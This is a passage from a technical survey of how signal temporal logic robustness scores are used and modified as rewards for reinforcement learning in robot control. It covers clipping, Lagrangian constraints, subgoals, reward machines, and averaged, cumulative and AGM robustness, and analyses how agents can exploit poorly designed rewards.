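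e^(β·r) for "eventually" formulas, and −e^(−β·r) for "always" formulas

where β is the sharpness constant written as k in the earlier formulas. They set it to 50.

These rewards treat extra margin very differently. Under "eventually", a single step with a margin of 1.5 adds as much reward as about 5 × 10²¹ steps with a margin of 0.5, so the learner has a very strong incentive to go deeper. Under "always", raising the margin from −0.1 to 0.1 adds about 148 to the reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds less than 0.01. Because the "always" reward is almost flat once the condition holds by a small margin, and severe violations are penalised very heavily, policy A scores higher than policy B.

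Aksaray and colleagues prove a bound on how much the substitute rewards can lose compared with the original aims. The proof assumes that the policy with the highest average sum also has the highest average logarithm of that sum. This holds when each policy has only one possible outcome, but it can fail when outcomes are random. When the aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying an "eventually" formula, the substitute gives a reward of e^50 for each step in the region and 1 for each step outside it, so in effect it rewards the average number of steps inside. Suppose one policy spends six steps in the region in half its runs and never arrives in the other half, while another spends one step there in every run. The first policy scores higher under the substitute because it averages three steps in the region against one, although the second satisfies the formula every time.

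Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, reward robustness at every step in another way. They translate the formula into a finite-state automaton that tracks the task's current stage. At each step, the agent receives the margin of the condition for moving to the next stage, or a penalty if it is closer to breaking the formula.

An agent that maximises the sum of this reward can do better by stalling. Suppose it must visit two goals, each with a radius of 0.2 metres, whose centres are 4 metres apart, and it moves 0.2 metres per step. Just outside the first goal, its margin is nearly zero. Once it enters, the reward becomes the margin for the second goal, about −3.6, and the rewards on the way there sum to roughly −30. If the agent instead hovered 0.01 metres outside the first goal for a 200-step episode, its total would be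 only −2. Li and Belta do not report such stalling, and their sample paths include agents that went on from one goal to the next, so the weakness is theoretical.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, a 2023 case study, describes an agent that exploited a summed reward, although the reward measured risk and not STL robustness. The agent learned to create dangerous situations for a mobile robot. When the reward accumulated over time, the agent repeatedly produced medium-risk situations instead of causing a collision. Ending the episode when the agent lingered near the robot reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers then rewarded the agent only for the highest risk reached in the episode. They found no more cases of the exploit in those test runs, and the agent caused more collisions, and more varied ones.

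### Observed and predicted cases

It is hard to find clear reports of min-max robustness causing extreme or overcautious behaviour in driving, drones or robot arms. The agent that continued to the far corner of the grid is a directly observed case, but a harmless one.

Li and Belta observed something closer to a harmful case, with a reward that resembles an unbounded margin. Their simulated agent had to visit goals while staying in a channel and avoiding two moving obstacles. Besides the robustness reward, it received a reward at every step equal to its distance from the nearer obstacle, with no upper limit. Some agents trained with a safety filter that corrected any action about to take them out of the channel. Agents without the filter kept further from the obstacles by leaving the channel.

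In the final tests, where the filter was always on, agents that had learned to leave the channel to get around obstacles were more likely to get stuck at its edge, and they completed the task less often than agents trained with the filter. However, the distance reward was separate from the formula, and the lower success rate can't be attributed to that reward alone, because training without the filter had also allowed agents to reach goals by leaving the channel.

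Li and colleagues report no extreme behaviour from their toaster robot, but its formula capped the score. The gripper had to reach a small region around the slot, and extra clearance from the table could not raise the score above the largest margin available in that region. Every task that involves reaching a region of limited size has such a cap, so success on these tasks is weak evidence about formulas without one.

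For those formulas, the expected behaviour follows from the mathematics. A car that only has to stay at least 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead scores highest by dropping back as far as possible. A drone that must stay above 2 metres, with no upper limit, scores highest by climbing. Adding an opposing requirement may stop the margin from growing, even if no predicate is bounded. If the car must also keep its speed above a threshold, falling back eventually brings its speed closer to that threshold. The best compromise then depends partly on whether the designer measured the gap in metres or feet.

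Researchers who grade policies by robustness can also miss that a policy is widening its margin more than the task needs, because a car that drops far behind the traffic scores higher than one that keeps a sensible distance.

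## Capping the margin or treating the formula as a constraint

A designer can end margin-chasing by deciding how much margin is enough and giving no reward for more. The most direct method is clipping, which replaces each predicate's margin f(x) with

min(f(x), m)

where m is the sufficient value, and then applies the usual minimums and maximums. If m is positive, clipping never changes the sign of a margin, so a positive score still means that the run satisfies the formula. A formula containing "not" needs one extra step. The designer first rewrites it so that "not" disappears into the predicates ("not above 5" becomes "at most 5") and then clips the new margins.

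### Clipping a two-part task

Suppose a drone must always fly above 2 metres and stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and the designer decides that a margin of half a metre is enough.

| Lowest height | Closest distance to wall | Margins | Score | Clipped margins | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
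| 12 | 9 | 10 and 8 | 8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 10 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without clipping, the drone's score keeps rising as it flies higher and further from the wall. Clipping gives the top score to every flight that stays above 2.5 metres and at least 1.5 metres from the wall. The learner then gains nothing by climbing to 12 metres, or by coming down if it is already there. Choosing among these flights requires another objective, such as energy or flight time.

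Clipping the margin also improves an objective that includes an energy cost. With a cost of 0.1·v², the runner described earlier did best at 5 metres per second whether it had to exceed 0.5 or 3. Clipping the margin at 0.1 lowers the best speed to 0.6 for the first requirement and 3.1 for the second. However, clipping doesn't stop a heavy energy penalty from outweighing the task, so with a cost of 2·v² the runner still goes too slowly.

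When the learner collects a reward at every step, clipping also limits how much good steps can compensate for a violation. In the earlier five-step example, the runner that slowed to 0.2 for one step had a summed margin of 5.7, against 0.5 for the steady runner. After clipping at 0.1, the totals are 0.1 and 0.5, so the runner that meets the requirement scores higher. But the other runner's total is still positive, and in a longer run enough good steps could offset its violation completely.

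Masking remains after clipping because the minimum and maximum still select a single margin. The uneven and flat traces both score 0.1 whether or not the designer clips margins at 0.2. Clipping also creates new ties. Without it, a brief touch with a margin of 0.6 scores higher than a long stay with a margin of 0.5, but with it both score 0.2. This removes the learner's incentive to give up the stay for a deeper touch but doesn't reward it for staying.

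### Clipped and scaled margins in practice

Bozkurt and colleagues use clipped margins in their experiments. A position x must rise above 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. They convert each margin into a number from 0 to 1, which they treat as the chance that the condition holds if the reading is slightly noisy. The credit for reaching the upper target stops growing at x = 4, and the penalty for nearing the unsafe region disappears below x = 5. Any turning point between 4 and 5 therefore earns full credit, while min-max robustness is highest only at 4.5.

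Another version, trained with a yes/no test in place of the clipped function, satisfied the formula about equally often, but the clipped version typically reached higher robustness. A capped reward for margin can therefore produce some margin without encouraging the learner to increase it indefinitely.

Scaling a margin to a fixed range is not the same as clipping it at a sufficient value. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use a related logic in which every predicate takes a value from 0 to 1. For a cart that must balance a hinged pole, the value of "balanced" is

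(0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209

with the angle in radians, or 0 if the pole leans further than 0.209 (about 12 degrees). The value is bounded, and it no longer depends on whether the designer measures angles in radians or degrees. But it reaches 1 only when the pole is exactly upright, so the learner still gains from every small correction. It is also 0 for every pole beyond the limit, so a near miss earns no more than a fall.

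Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded rewards with yes/no versions of the same specifications. On Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-part pendulum, average task completion during training was 94.8% with the graded reward and 4.8% with the yes/no one. On the cart task the averages were much closer, at 33.3% and 30.9%, and on the Frozen Lake grid the yes/no reward did slightly better. They did not test unbounded robustness, so the results support graded feedback but don't show how much the upper bound contributed. Their logic also keeps the minimum and maximum, so masking still occurs.

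Clipping becomes a problem when disturbances exceed the chosen margin. A drone at 2.5 metres survives a gust that pushes it down by 0.4 metres but not one that pushes it down by 0.8, while a drone at 3 metres survives both. Both drones get the same clipped score, so an energy penalty favours the lower one. In practice the finished system ends up with a margin of m, so the designer needs a reasonable estimate of the disturbances before training starts.

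### Requiring a margin while optimising something else

The designer can require robustness of at least some small ε and minimise energy among the behaviours that meet this condition, instead of adding a task score to an energy penalty. With ε = 0.1, the runner's lowest-energy steady speed that meets the condition is 0.6, and the designer doesn't need to choose a weight for trading speed against energy. For min-max robustness, the condition is equivalent to satisfying a slightly stricter formula, because subtracting 0.1 from every margin lowers every minimum and maximum by 0.1.

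When outcomes are random, the designer also has to specify what the requirement applies to. A threshold on average robustness would be a poor choice, because the earlier policy B, which averaged 1.1, would pass a threshold of 0.1 while failing in three runs out of ten.

Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, avoid this problem by leaving the size of the margin out of the constraint. At each step, their method checks whether the inner formula holds over the most recent steps. For an "always" task, the logic reward is

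−e^(−β·s), where s is 1 if the inner formula holds and 0 if it does not

With β = 100, the reward is −1 at a violating step and almost exactly 0 at a satisfying one, so a margin of 0.01 gives practically the same reward as a margin of 40.

They write J for the expected total of the ordinary reward, such as the negative of fuel use, and J_STL for the expected total of the logic reward. Both totals give less weight to later steps. The aim is to maximise J subject to J_STL ≥ l, where l is a threshold that the designer sets. Standard learning algorithms cannot handle such a constraint directly, so Ikemoto and Ushio use Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the constraint into the objective:

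L = J + κ·(J_STL − l)

The number κ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative and sets how much the constraint counts. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm records the ordinary reward and the logic reward separately.
2. Two neural networks, called critics, learn to predict the two totals from these records.
3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the predicted value of J + κ·J_STL.
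4. The algorithm adjusts κ. In its simplest form the update is κ ← max(0, κ − η·(J_STL − l)), where η is a small step size.

If the policy falls short of the threshold, the bracketed term in the last step is negative, so κ rises and the next policy updates put more weight on the formula. If the policy exceeds the threshold, κ falls and fuel counts for more.

In the runner example, let J be −v² and the constraint be v ≥ 0.6. For a given κ, the best speed is κ/2. At κ = 0.4 the runner moves at 0.2, which is too slow, so κ rises. At κ = 2 it moves at 1.0, faster than necessary, so κ falls. Both settle when κ is 1.2 and the speed is 0.6. This corresponds to an energy weight of about 0.83 in the earlier reward, which the designer would otherwise have had to find by trial and error. κ also adjusts if the requirement changes.

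### The constraint in a trained robot

Ikemoto and Ushio tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot with small random errors in its movement. One task required the robot to visit each of two regions within 99 steps of every time step from 0 to 900. The other required it to enter either region by step 450 and stay there for 49 more steps. The ordinary reward penalised fuel use and leaving the working area.

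The method worked poorly when training began with both objectives. On the repeated-visit task, the robot rarely satisfied the formula at first, so κ grew until fuel had effectively no influence on training, and learning took a long time. On the staying task, the logic reward remained far below its threshold. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore spent the first 300,000 of 600,000 training steps on the logic reward alone. After this pre-training, the logic reward came close to its threshold on both tasks, and the robot then improved its ordinary reward. The experiment shows that the constraint can work, but not whether it works better than a robustness reward, because they did not compare the two.

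The threshold is also harder to interpret than "satisfy the formula". For the repeated-visit task, Ikemoto and Ushio set l = −40, with each step counting 1% less than the one before. If the robot needs 40 steps to visit both regions for the first time, those steps bring its total to about −33, nearly 7 above the threshold. The robot could then stop visiting the regions from about step 266 onwards and still meet the threshold, because late violations carry so little weight. In the staying task, the threshold requires a much longer stay than the formula does. They set l = 35 with a reward of at most 1 per step, but a robot that stays in a region just long enough to satisfy the formula collects the reward at only one step. They report that success rates rose along with the logic reward, but the threshold does not guarantee a particular success rate.

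This method ends margin-chasing because extra depth doesn't affect the logic reward. It reduces masking over time, since every violating step counts, but it doesn't reduce masking within the inner formula. A robot that has visited one of the two regions in the last 100 steps gets the same −1 as a robot that has visited neither. Without margins, the robot also gets no partial credit for approaching the missing region, which probably explains part of the need for pre-training.

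A robot trained under disturbances learns to stay only as far from the edge of a region as those disturbances make necessary. Ikemoto and Ushio note that a higher threshold produces more conservative policies. A designer who expects rougher conditions after training can also shrink the target regions in the formula, which restores a fixed safety margin but uses more fuel.

### Splitting the task into timed subgoals

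A designer can also reward the learner for completing stages of the task instead of for the margin by which it satisfies the formula. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits an STL formula into reach subtasks, which require a condition to hold at a particular time, and invariance subtasks, which require a condition to hold throughout an interval. "Always" already specifies its interval, but "eventually" leaves the time open, so the method has to choose one.

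For a task that requires visiting regions A and B, in either order, within 160 steps, the method might choose step 35 for A and step 120 for B. This schedule turns the formula into an ordered list of goals. To find good schedules, the method starts from random times and repeatedly shifts one of them by a single step. A critic, trained along with the policy, predicts each schedule's reward. The search always accepts a shift that raises the prediction and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. Training mixes these schedules with random ones and the most successful earlier ones.

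The policy then receives half the margin of its current subgoal at each step, a reward of 20 for completing a subgoal, and another 20 for completing all of them without breaking a constraint such as avoiding an obstacle. Breaking a constraint incurs a penalty, which is −3 in most of the test environments. At the end of the run, the policy also receives the ordinary robustness score.

Meng and colleagues tested ten tasks in each of five simulated environments. Their baselines included a recurrent network, an evolutionary search, a method that follows the slope of a smoothed score, and a version of the history-based learner by Aksaray and colleagues, all trained on robustness. The full method succeeded in 87.5% of cases with a simple moving point, compared with 84.1% for the best baseline. It succeeded in 86.5% of cases with a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, while most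 baselines stayed below 10% on both. The comparison favored the baselines, because they had ten attempts from each starting position and kept the best, while the full method had one.

The subgoal bonus does not explain most of this gain. On the moving-point tasks, Meng and colleagues removed parts of the reward in turn.

| Reward used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Final robustness only | 11.7% |
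| Final robustness and constraint penalty | 46.9% |
| Final robustness, constraint penalty and subgoal bonus | 49.8% |
| Final robustness, constraint penalty and margin of current subgoal | 84.6% |
| All of these | 89.0% |

The bonus for progress added about 3 percentage points to the reward with a constraint penalty, while the margin of the current subgoal added about 38. So the method still depends heavily on rewarding margin, though only for one subgoal at a time, and it does not clip that margin. The tasks in the study involve reaching regions of limited size, which caps the reward, but a subgoal such as "speed above 0.5" would again reward the learner for going ever faster.

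Splitting the task reduces masking, because the learner gets credit for A even if it later fails to reach B. But the credit depends on the schedule, so a robot that passes through B at step 60 and is elsewhere at step 120 has satisfied the formula but earns no bonus for B under the schedule above. The method also excludes formulas with "or" and formulas that nest "eventually" inside "always", such as repeated visits to a region.

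### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that records which stage of a task the learner has reached and assigns a reward to each move between stages. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, the designer defines the stages by hand and uses short STL formulas to detect the events that connect them. An event can occur when the robustness of its formula passes a chosen threshold, and any margin beyond that threshold has no effect on the machine.

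One test required an agent to pick up a key and open a door. In the largest grid, 12 by 12 cells, agents trained with the reward machine scored 0.979 on average, against 0.197 for agents trained on the environment's own reward for opening the door. The baseline average and its spread imply that only one of the five baseline agents learned the task. In the 7-by-7 grid, the two methods did equally well. The comparison shows the value of rewarding an intermediate stage, but the baseline did not use robustness.

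The other test shows how the choice of stages can mislead a learner. A cart balancing a pole had to move left to region A, then right to region B, and stay there. It received a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed on the left and collected 2 per step, for a total of about 800. Moving on to B would have brought about 3,000, so the intermediate reward had led these agents to a suboptimal strategy. The researchers then added a formula that ended any episode in which the cart stayed on the left for too long, and all ten training runs reached about 3,000.

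Bozkurt and colleagues derive the automaton from the STL formula, which leaves fewer such choices to the designer. When an "and" creates two obligations, their reward machine divides a fixed weight equally between them, and the reward at each step is proportional to the total weight in acceptable stages. Progress on one obligation therefore counts even if the other lags behind, unlike with a minimum. However, a policy that meets one obligation and fails the other can still collect part of the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it achieves the maximum possible return, but a return slightly below the maximum does not guarantee this.

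They compared this reward with robustness computed at every step, in five simulated control environments. The baseline policies, trained on robustness, either saw the last 5, 50 or 500 readings or used a recurrent network as memory. On a task of visiting two targets in order while staying safe, the reward machine reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and did better than the baselines in every environment except a robot arm called Fetch, where the baselines were competitive. When the task also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each target visit, the baselines became much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near full satisfaction. However, the reward machine also gave its policies a compact record of the task stage and the elapsed time, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of a better reward from that of a better memory.

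Rewards for progress lose information about safety margins when an event is a yes/no test. A robot that touches the edge of a region advances to the next stage just like one that reaches the centre, even if a small push would have made it miss. The designer can require the robot to go deeper into the region by raising the event's robustness threshold, or use clipped margins as Bozkurt and colleagues do. Meng and colleagues define their problem for systems without random disturbances, so their success rates do not measure how well the policies would withstand such disturbances.

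## Averaged and cumulative robustness

Clipping stops a learner from trying to increase a margin indefinitely, but the score still depends on a single critical point. Averaged robustness spreads the credit over time by replacing the minimum or maximum over a window with a mean. Cumulative robustness adds up the margins. Researchers in control and verification proposed several of these scores between 2015 and 2019, mostly for purposes other than reinforcement learning. The scores differ in which operators they change and in whether their sign still shows that a run satisfies its formula.

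### A mean in place of the minimum

*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) presents a score meant for fast optimisation in model predictive control, where a controller uses a model of the system to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. The score uses a mean, which is a linear function of the margins, so it avoids the yes-or-no variables that make min-max robustness slow to optimise.

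If a condition φ must always hold from step a to step b, their score is

(A(a) + A(a+1) + … + A(b)) / (b − a + 1)

where A(k) is the score of φ at step k. For "φ until ψ", they take the mean score of φ up to the step where ψ takes over and the score of ψ at that step, and average these two numbers. The handover step is whichever one gives the highest result. "Eventually" and "or" keep their maximum, and "and" keeps its minimum.

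The uneven trace (0.5 at four steps and 0.1 at the fifth) now scores 0.42, while the flat trace still scores 0.1. The long stay and the brief touch both still score 0.5, because "eventually" has not changed. In the gripper run, the obstacle score rises from 0.3 to 0.64, but "and" takes the smaller of the obstacle and goal scores, so the run still scores 0.1. The mean therefore removes masking between the time steps of an "always" requirement but not between the parts of an "and".

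A mean also reflects how long a violation lasts. Min-max robustness ranks the run at −0.2 for all five steps above the run at −0.25 for one step and 0.5 for the other four. The mean reverses this ranking, because it is −0.2 for the first run and 0.35 for the second. Both runs violate "always", but the second now has a positive score.

### Compensation

A mean lets large margins at some steps compensate for a violation at another, which breaks soundness. Suppose a condition must hold at all four steps of a run, and the margins are 2, 2, 2 and −1. The mean is 1.25, although the run violates the formula and has a min-max robustness of −1. A run with a margin of 0.5 at every step satisfies the formula but has a mean of 0.5, so training on the mean would favor the violating run.

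In this example, the mean would be negative only if the last margin fell below −6. In a longer window, the good steps can offset a larger violation. If a run has a margin of 2 at 99 steps out of 100, the mean is negative only if the remaining margin is below −198. Even with margins capped at 0.1, the 99 good steps could offset a violation of up to 9.9.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2017) acknowledge in *Robust Motion Planning employing Signal Temporal Logic* that a positive score does not prove satisfaction, so they use the mean only to choose among plans that satisfy the formula. For an "always" requirement, the controller maximises the mean margin while keeping the margin at or above zero at every step. This rules out the run with −1 at its last step, whatever its mean. When the system's motion follows linear equations, the formulas they consider without "or" lead to a linear program, a type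 of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

They also keep "eventually" linear by fixing in advance the step at which the condition should hold. This is usually the last step of the window, which gives the system the most time to meet the condition. The brief touch, which meets the condition only at the first step, would score −0.5 under this rule, so the controller would reject it even though it satisfies the formula. The rule errs on the side of caution, excluding some valid runs but admitting no invalid ones.

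A plan can meet the constraint and have a high mean even if its worst step has no margin. The controller prefers a plan with margins 0, 4, 4 and 4, whose mean is 3, to one with 2.5 at every step, though both meet the constraint. The slightest push in the wrong direction at the first plan's first step would break the formula, while the second plan tolerates any disturbance that lowers its margins by less than 2.5. Requiring a margin of at least some ε at every step would restore a guaranteed buffer. Lindemann and Dimarogonas expect the mean to perform better in control than the minimum, which is plausible when disturbances are random and mild, but the mean alone does not guarantee a buffer.

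A reinforcement learner usually can't apply this remedy directly, because it has no model for ruling out violating runs beforehand. It would need a method such as the Lagrangian relaxation of Ikemoto and Ushio, which constrains an expected total rather than every step of every run.

In *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) consider the ordinary mean suitable for "eventually", where one large margin should raise the score considerably, but not for "always". They argue that a single step close to violation should lower an "always" score sharply, and that an ordinary mean lets the other steps mask its effect.

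### Separate positive and negative scores

Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, had already noticed that positive and negative margins cancel in a mean, and they give each run two scores. The positive score treats negative margins as zero, and the negative score treats positive margins as zero. With a simple mean, the margins 2, 2, 2 and −1 would give a positive score of 1.5 and a negative score of −0.25, so the violation remains visible in the negative score however large the positive score is.

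But a learner needs a single number, and adding the two scores gives 1.25 again. One solution is to reward only the negative score until it reaches zero, and only the positive score after that. AGM robustness, a later score, follows this approach, using one kind of mean for satisfied formulas and another for violated ones.

Akazaki and Hasuo leave the ordinary STL operators as they are and add averaged versions of them, so a designer chooses where averaging applies. Their averaged "eventually" does not take the mean of the margins themselves. It takes the mean of the best margin reached so far. Over a window from 0 to T, the positive score is

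(1/T) · ∫₀ᵀ M(τ) dτ

where M(τ) is the largest margin up to time τ, or 0 if no margin has been positive yet.

They use the example of an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. If its margin is −1 before it operates and 1 afterwards, min-max robustness is 1 whether it takes 1 millisecond or 9.99. Averaged robustness is 0.9 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so the averaged operator means "eventually, and the sooner the better". A designer can combine it with the ordinary operator to give full credit up to a deadline and gradually less credit for some time after it.

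Because M(τ) never falls, the score does not reward staying. If each step counts as one unit of time, the long stay and the brief touch both score 0.5. A touch of the same depth at the fourth step instead of the first would score 0.125.

The averaged "always" takes the mean of the worst margin so far. It is not sound on its own, since the margins 2, 2, 2 and −1 again give a positive score of 1.5. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore keep the ordinary "always" for the required period and use the averaged version only for the period after it. The combined formula means "for the whole required period, and preferably longer". They prove that if the combined formula has a positive score above zero, so does the original. The same holds when an averaged "eventually" replaces an ordinary one.

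### Using averages to find faults

Akazaki and Hasuo designed these operators for falsification, the search for inputs that make a system violate a requirement. Falsification works by simulating one input after another to find lower scores. They tested the operators on a simulated automatic transmission with throttle and brake as inputs.

In one task, the search had to find a way of reaching fourth gear within four seconds. The gear signal takes only the values 1 and −1, so every failed attempt gets the same min-max robustness and the search can't rank them. The averaged version adds a preference that the car stay out of fourth gear until ten seconds. An attempt that never reaches fourth gear then scores 1, while reaching it at seven seconds scores 0.5 and at five seconds about 0.17. The search can use these scores to rank failed attempts by how close they came to the four-second limit.

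Trials of both versions of the formula used the same software and at most 1,000 simulations each. These results are for the hardest setting of each task.

| What the search had to achieve | Trials | Successes with ordinary formula | Successes with averaged formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the engine below 2,000 rpm for 40 seconds | 100 | 32 | 81 |
| Keep the engine between 3,500 and 4,500 rpm for 10 seconds | 100 | 45 | 74 |
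| Reach fourth gear within 4 seconds | 20 | 0 | 17 |
| Never stay in third gear for a full second | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Leave a gear within 0.8 seconds of shifting into it | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Exceed 85 km/h within 10 seconds with the engine below 4,500 rpm | 20 | 12 | 12 |

The averaged formula helped most on hard tasks where ordinary robustness gave little guidance. In easier settings, both versions usually succeeded, and averaging sometimes slowed the search. When the time limit for leaving a gear was two seconds, the averaged formula needed a mean of 43 simulations, compared with 27 for the ordinary one. In the gear tasks, each simulation also took up to about 50% longer to run and score with the averaged formula.

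These results show that averaging can guide a search, but its side effects matter less in falsification than in reinforcement learning. A falsification search stops at the first run that violates the averaged formula, and that run also violates the original formula, except in borderline cases at the edge of the time window. A reinforcement learner keeps optimizing after its first success, so it also responds to any preferences that averaging adds.

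### Counting or adding up the good steps

In *Temporal Logic as Filtering* (2015), Rodionova, Bartocci and colleagues compare temporal operators to filters, which engineers use to process a signal by taking weighted averages over a sliding window. Their conditions are simply true or false at each step. With equal weights, the score for "eventually" over N steps is

(number of steps at which the condition holds) / N

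The long stay therefore scores 1 and the brief touch scores 0.25. Other weightings, such as a bell-shaped curve, give less weight to steps near the edge of the window. Rodionova and colleagues do not average "always". It scores 1 if the condition holds throughout and 0 otherwise, so the uneven and flat traces both score 1.

For discrete-time signals, the score is above zero exactly when the run satisfies the formula. It is never negative, so every run that violates the formula scores zero, even a near miss. Rodionova and colleagues proposed the score to measure how often a signal satisfies a formula, and they illustrate it on plotted signals, not on controllers. They list a more informative score for unsatisfied formulas as future work.

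Cumulative robustness adds up the margins at each time step. Haghighi and colleagues proposed a smooth score of this kind in 2019. Their example requires a signal to lie between 1 and 3 at some point in ten steps. A simple sum of the positive margins is 10 for a signal that stays at 2 throughout, and 1 for a signal that is at 2 for one step and outside the band for the rest.

Varnai and Dimarogonas describe cumulative scores as a way to make robustness smoother and easier to optimise in real time, but note that such scores had generally lost soundness. The sum of the positive margins is sound for "eventually", since it is positive exactly when at least one margin is, but not for "always", because it ignores negative margins. Summing all the margins instead would let positive margins offset negative ones.

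A sum and a mean rank runs in the same order if the window has a fixed length, but they can differ when "and" joins requirements with different windows. Suppose a robot must visit one region within 4 steps and another within 100, the margin at the centre of each is 0.5, and "and" takes the minimum of the two scores. If the robot is at the first centre for all 4 steps and at the second for 5 of the 100, the sums are 2 and 2.5. The minimum is the score for the 4-step requirement, which cannot rise, so more time in the second region does not increase the reward. The means are 0.5 and 0.025, so the minimum is the score for the 100-step requirement, and more time in the second region does increase it.

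The following table applies all these scores to the two pairs of example traces. The row for the averaged operators gives their positive scores.

| Score | Uneven trace, "always" | Flat trace, "always" | Long stay, "eventually" | Brief touch, "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max robustness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean margin under "always" only | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaged operators (best or worst margin so far) | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
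| Share of steps under "eventually" only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sum of positive margins | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Only the sum breaks both ties. The averaged "always" breaks its tie because the step with the 0.1 margin comes last. If that step came first, the worst margin so far would be 0.1 throughout, and both traces would score 0.1.

### When "eventually" comes to mean "stay"

A score that counts or adds up the steps that satisfy the condition under "eventually" rewards every such step after the first, so a learner gains by lingering even if the task needs only a brief visit. A delivery robot that has to pass a checkpoint would score higher by parking there. The AGM robustness of Mehdipour and colleagues creates the same incentive because it averages positive margins under "eventually".

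Lingering does more harm when the robot has another task to complete. Suppose a robot starts at the centre of region A and has ten steps, including the first, to visit A and then B. Each region has a radius of 0.5, so the margin at its centre is 0.5. The centres are 4 units apart and the robot moves 1 unit per step, so it spends three steps outside both regions on the way. The formula is "eventually in A, and eventually in B". In the table, the "mean positive margin" and "best margin so far" columns show the smaller of the scores for A and B, and the last column shows the sum of the positive margins for both.

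| Plan | Steps in A | Steps in B | Min-max robustness | Mean positive margin | Best margin so far, averaged | Sum for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.5 |
| Divide the time | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Leave at the last moment | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| Never leave A | 10 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The sum is highest for the robot that never visits B. The three travel steps add nothing, so leaving A lowers the sum by 1.5 no matter when the robot leaves, and a longer journey would lower it further. A learner that receives the positive margins for both regions at every step would therefore learn to fail the task, unless it can recover the lost reward after the ten steps.

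Keeping the minimum for "and" prevents this failure, because a plan that never reaches B scores 0. The mean positive margin still rewards dividing the time between A and B, so the robot waits in A for three more steps than the task needs. Akazaki and Hasuo's averaged operator rewards leaving at once, because the visit to A earns full credit at the first step and only an earlier arrival at B can raise the score. This operator can cause a different problem if moving fast has drawbacks, such as higher energy use.

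Nesting the operators changes the incentive again. If the designer writes "eventually, be in A and from there eventually reach B", and averages only the outer "eventually", every step in A counts as long as B still follows. Leaving A at once scores 0.05, dividing the time between A and B scores 0.2, and leaving A at the last moment scores 0.3. The highest-scoring plan reaches B at the tenth step, so a one-step delay would make it fail. Min-max robustness gives all three plans the same score, so it gives the robot no incentive to choose the riskiest one.

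A designer can avoid unwanted lingering by deciding for each "eventually" whether to average it. The maximum works when a brief visit is enough, and the averaged operator of Akazaki and Hasuo works when the visit should happen soon. If the robot should stay for part of the window, *Signal Convolution Logic* (2018) provides an operator for specifying how much of the time a condition must hold.

### Averaging as a reward for balancing a pole

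In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used the filtering score of Rodionova and colleagues to train a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The standard reward was 1 for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. They observed that a learner could exploit this reward by letting the cart drift slowly enough to stay within the limits until the episode ended.

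The replacement formula required the pole to stay within 2 degrees and the cart within 0.5 units at all times, and the cart's speed to eventually fall below 0.01. It was scored over 15-step segments, and each step received its own reward. The formula only requires the cart to slow down at some point, but a score that counts the slow steps gives the learner extra reward for keeping the cart nearly still, which is useful in this task.

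Balakrishnan and Deshmukh trained two learners with the same algorithm and settings, one on each reward, and repeated the training with several random seeds. In episodes of at most 500 steps, the learner with the new reward kept the pole up longer from early in training. The improvement can't be credited to averaging alone, because the new reward also had tighter limits and looked several steps ahead, and the researchers did not train a third learner on min-max robustness. Their training curves show how long the pole stayed up and how much reward the learner collected, but not whether the cart stopped drifting.

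## Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness

Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, which Mehdipour and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives credit for every time step without letting large margins outweigh a violation. It uses one kind of mean for satisfied formulas and another for violated ones. It also averages over the parts of an "and" or an "or", whereas most earlier averaged scores kept the minimum and maximum.

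### How the score works

The calculation starts from the rescaled and halved margins described earlier, which equal each original margin divided by the width of the signal's range.

For an "and" whose parts score a₁ to aₘ, there are two rules:

- If every part is positive, the score is ((1 + a₁) · … · (1 + aₘ))^(1/m) − 1, which is the geometric mean of the numbers 1 + aᵢ, minus 1.
- If any part is zero or negative, the score is the ordinary mean of the parts, with every positive part counted as zero.

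The rules for "or" are the mirror image:

- If any part is positive, the score is the ordinary mean of the parts, with every negative part counted as zero.
- If no part is positive, the score is 1 − ((1 − a₁) · … · (1 − aₘ))^(1/m).

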